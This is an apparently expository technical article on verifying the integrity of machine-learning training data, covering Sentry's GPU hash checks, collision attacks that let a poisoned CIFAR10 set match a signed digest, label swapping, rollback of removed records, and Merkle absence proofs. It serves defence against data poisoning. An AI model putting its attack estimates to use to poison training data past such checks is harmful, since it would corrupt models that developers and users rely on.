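CIFAR10, one of the datasets in Sentry's tests, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 bytes each. Suppose an attacker poisons 17,232 of them and uses the other 32,768 to restore the original total. The attacker needs about 2³² variants of each of these other images, and can make them by changing the lowest bit of up to 32 bytes, which is too small a change to see. The formula gives 2⁴⁷ steps for a 64-byte digest. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take 39 hours, and it would need several terabytes of working storage. The poisoned dataset would then match the honest provider's signature.

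For a 2 KB digest, the same method needs about 2²⁵⁶ steps, even if the attacker can vary any number of records. Wagner estimated that a sum needs well over 1,600 bits for even modest security, about three times Sentry's 512. He also showed that an attacker could break a 256-bit sum proposed for network disks in about 2²⁸ steps.

Attacks have improved since. Tang, Sun and Gong (2025), in *On the Regularity of the Generalized Birthday Problem*, describe a faster way to find collisions, which lowers the estimated work for iSHAKE256, a similar hash, from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁸⁹. If it works equally well on LtHash, finding a collision in a 64-byte digest would take about 2³⁷ steps. Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Wagner's k-Tree Revisited*, greatly reduced the memory needed when the attacker varies many records, and name LtHash among the hashes that such attacks target.

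Sentry could switch to the longer digest, but each record would then need 32 times as much hash output, so its published speeds would no longer apply. It could also use a secret key, which Meta's code supports. Without the key, an attacker can't compute the hashes for the search. But everyone who checks the data must hold the key, which rules out public datasets.

### Sentry checks the total after the last batch

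In Sentry, each provider signs the digest of its own dataset, and every record carries the provider's ID. When a shuffled batch arrives in GPU memory, the program sorts the records by provider, hashes them and adds the results to a running sum for each provider. The batch then goes on to cropping, resizing and training. After the last batch, the program compares the sums with the signed digests.

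Gan and Ghodsi tested this on CIFAR10 and on about 40,000 short texts from the Hellaswag dataset, with the records divided among 16 providers. The whole pipeline ran up to 27 times as fast as a CPU version for the images and up to 10 times as fast for the texts. Faster hashing explains only part of the gain for images. With batches of 32, checking took 41 per cent of the CPU version's time, so removing the check would have made that version only 1.7 times as fast. Most of the rest must come from moving other work to the GPU.

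Sentry's check took 13 per cent of the pipeline's time for images and 5 per cent for text. Going from one provider to 128 made the check 15 per cent slower, so mixing sources adds little time.

The digest covers a record's raw data, such as the pixels of an image. Gan and Ghodsi don't mention including the label, which identifies what the image shows. If the digest leaves it out, an attacker can relabel every stop sign as a speed limit sign and the sums will still match. The program should hash each image and its label together, because separate hashes would let an attacker swap labels between images without changing the sum.

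The sums also match only if the program counts every record exactly once, even when the job reads it several times. If the developer filters out some of a provider's data, the program must hash the discarded records too, or the developer must sign a new digest for what remains.

### Finding a bad record before the model learns from it

Sentry compares the totals after the model has trained on the data. One pass over a small image dataset may take minutes, but a large language model may go through most of its data only once, so the check might not finish until the day training ends. A failed check also wouldn't identify the bad record, so the developer wouldn't know which checkpoint was the last clean one.

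Hashing the whole dataset before training doesn't solve this, because the storage can return different data when the training job reads it again. The alternatives below check the data as the job reads it. The figures assume a billion 4 KB records and a single 30-day pass.

| What the job checks | When it finds a changed record | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One sum for the whole dataset | Up to 30 days later | 2 KB |
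| A sum for each of 1,000 segments | Up to 43 minutes later | 2 MB; the job can shuffle only within segments |
| An inclusion proof for each record | Before training on it | 960 bytes and about 15 microseconds per record |
| Each record against a list of all leaf hashes | Before training on it | 32 GB of trusted memory |

The proofs would add about a quarter to the data the job reads, but checking them would take only about four hours on one processor core over the whole run. This overhead is negligible for a large language model, which does a lot of computation on each record. It matters more for small image models, which process records so quickly that the GPU may already have to wait for data to load. If the job uses the list of leaf hashes instead, it checks the list against the root once and then only hashes each record.

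If the developer discovers tampering afterwards, it most needs to know which records changed. Ali and Cassioli point out that downloading a clean copy of the data fixes future training but not the model already in use. Two flipped labels might call for minor retraining, while thousands would call for an incident response.

Their tree for tables has a leaf for every cell, which includes the column name and row number, so it can locate a single changed label. In tests on 50-row tables, it took 4.1 to 29.7 times as long to build as a tree with one leaf per row. Building it took about 0.13 milliseconds per cell, and at that rate a table with 100 million cells would take over three and a half hours. Deleting a row would also change the leaves of all the rows below it.

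### When removed records come back

Suppose version 1 of a dataset contains 40 poisoned records. The developer removes them in version 2, then removes three more in version 3 at the request of the person they describe. If an attacker then restores version 1 with its signed root or lattice digest, all 43 records return. As with checkpoints, the job can detect this only if it gets the current root or digest from a trusted anchor.

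If a developer is approved to return to an old version of the dataset, for example to reproduce an earlier result, the records deleted since then will come back too, even if the latest version is anchored. The developer should therefore keep a separate list of removed records, anchor its root, and have every job skip them, whichever version it loads.

Lattice digests make such removals easy to audit. An auditor with the 43 removed records can subtract their hashes from the digest of version 1 and compare the result with the digest of version 3. If the two match, the developer removed those records and changed nothing else. This check works only if the remaining records keep their original numbers.

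Neither kind of digest can prove that the developer destroyed the data. The attacker may still have a copy, and a model trained on version 1 may still reflect the deleted records.

### Proving that a record is absent

Someone who asked for their record to be deleted may want proof that the current version of the training data doesn't contain it. An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a record is present, but proving absence requires showing every leaf. Prumo, Cesena and colleagues note in *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (2024) that a lattice digest supports neither kind of proof.

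Sorting the leaves makes short absence proofs possible. Suppose a dataset contains four records with these ID numbers:

```
position     0     1     2     3
record ID    12    25    31    47
```

To prove that record 28 is absent, the developer supplies the leaves for 25 and 31 with their inclusion proofs. The proofs show that these leaves are at positions 1 and 2, so no leaf for 28 can lie between them. For an ID below 12, the first leaf is enough. For an ID above 47, the developer supplies the last leaf and the leaf count, which the commitment must include. With a billion records, a proof contains at most 60 hashes, or just under 2 KB.

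The proof depends on the leaves being correctly sorted by ID. A dishonest developer could put record 28 after record 47 and still present 25 and 31 as neighbours. An auditor therefore has to read all the leaves once for each version and confirm that each ID is higher than the one before it.

How much a proof of absence covers also depends on the choice of ID. If the ID is a hash of the record's contents, changing one pixel of a deleted photograph gives it a new ID, and the proof of absence for the old ID remains valid even if the altered copy is still in the training data. Sorting by the person's account number would cover every record filed under that account, but not a copy filed under another.

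A sorted tree has the same root whatever order the records arrive in, so it also solves the shuffling problem. However, inserting a record in the middle shifts all the later leaves. Rebuilding the tree for a billion records from saved leaf hashes would take about eight minutes on one core, which is acceptable for a dataset that changes a few times a month. Rebuilding was too slow for Solana, a cryptocurrency network that wanted a new hash of all its accounts in every block and was planning for billions of accounts. Prumo and colleagues therefore replaced a sorted Merkle tree with a 2 KB lattice digest, giving up the tree's proofs.

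An absence proof applies to one dataset, and a developer could still train on another. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check which dataset was used when a company pays someone else to train its model. The company fixes the dataset and the order of the batches in advance. The trainer commits to its intermediate results in a Merkle tree before auditors pick random stretches of the run to repeat. In tests, the auditors caught every attack, including tampering with the data, and the checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation. But auditors have to tolerate small differences between GPUs, so one forbidden record in a large batch might change the result too little for them to notice.
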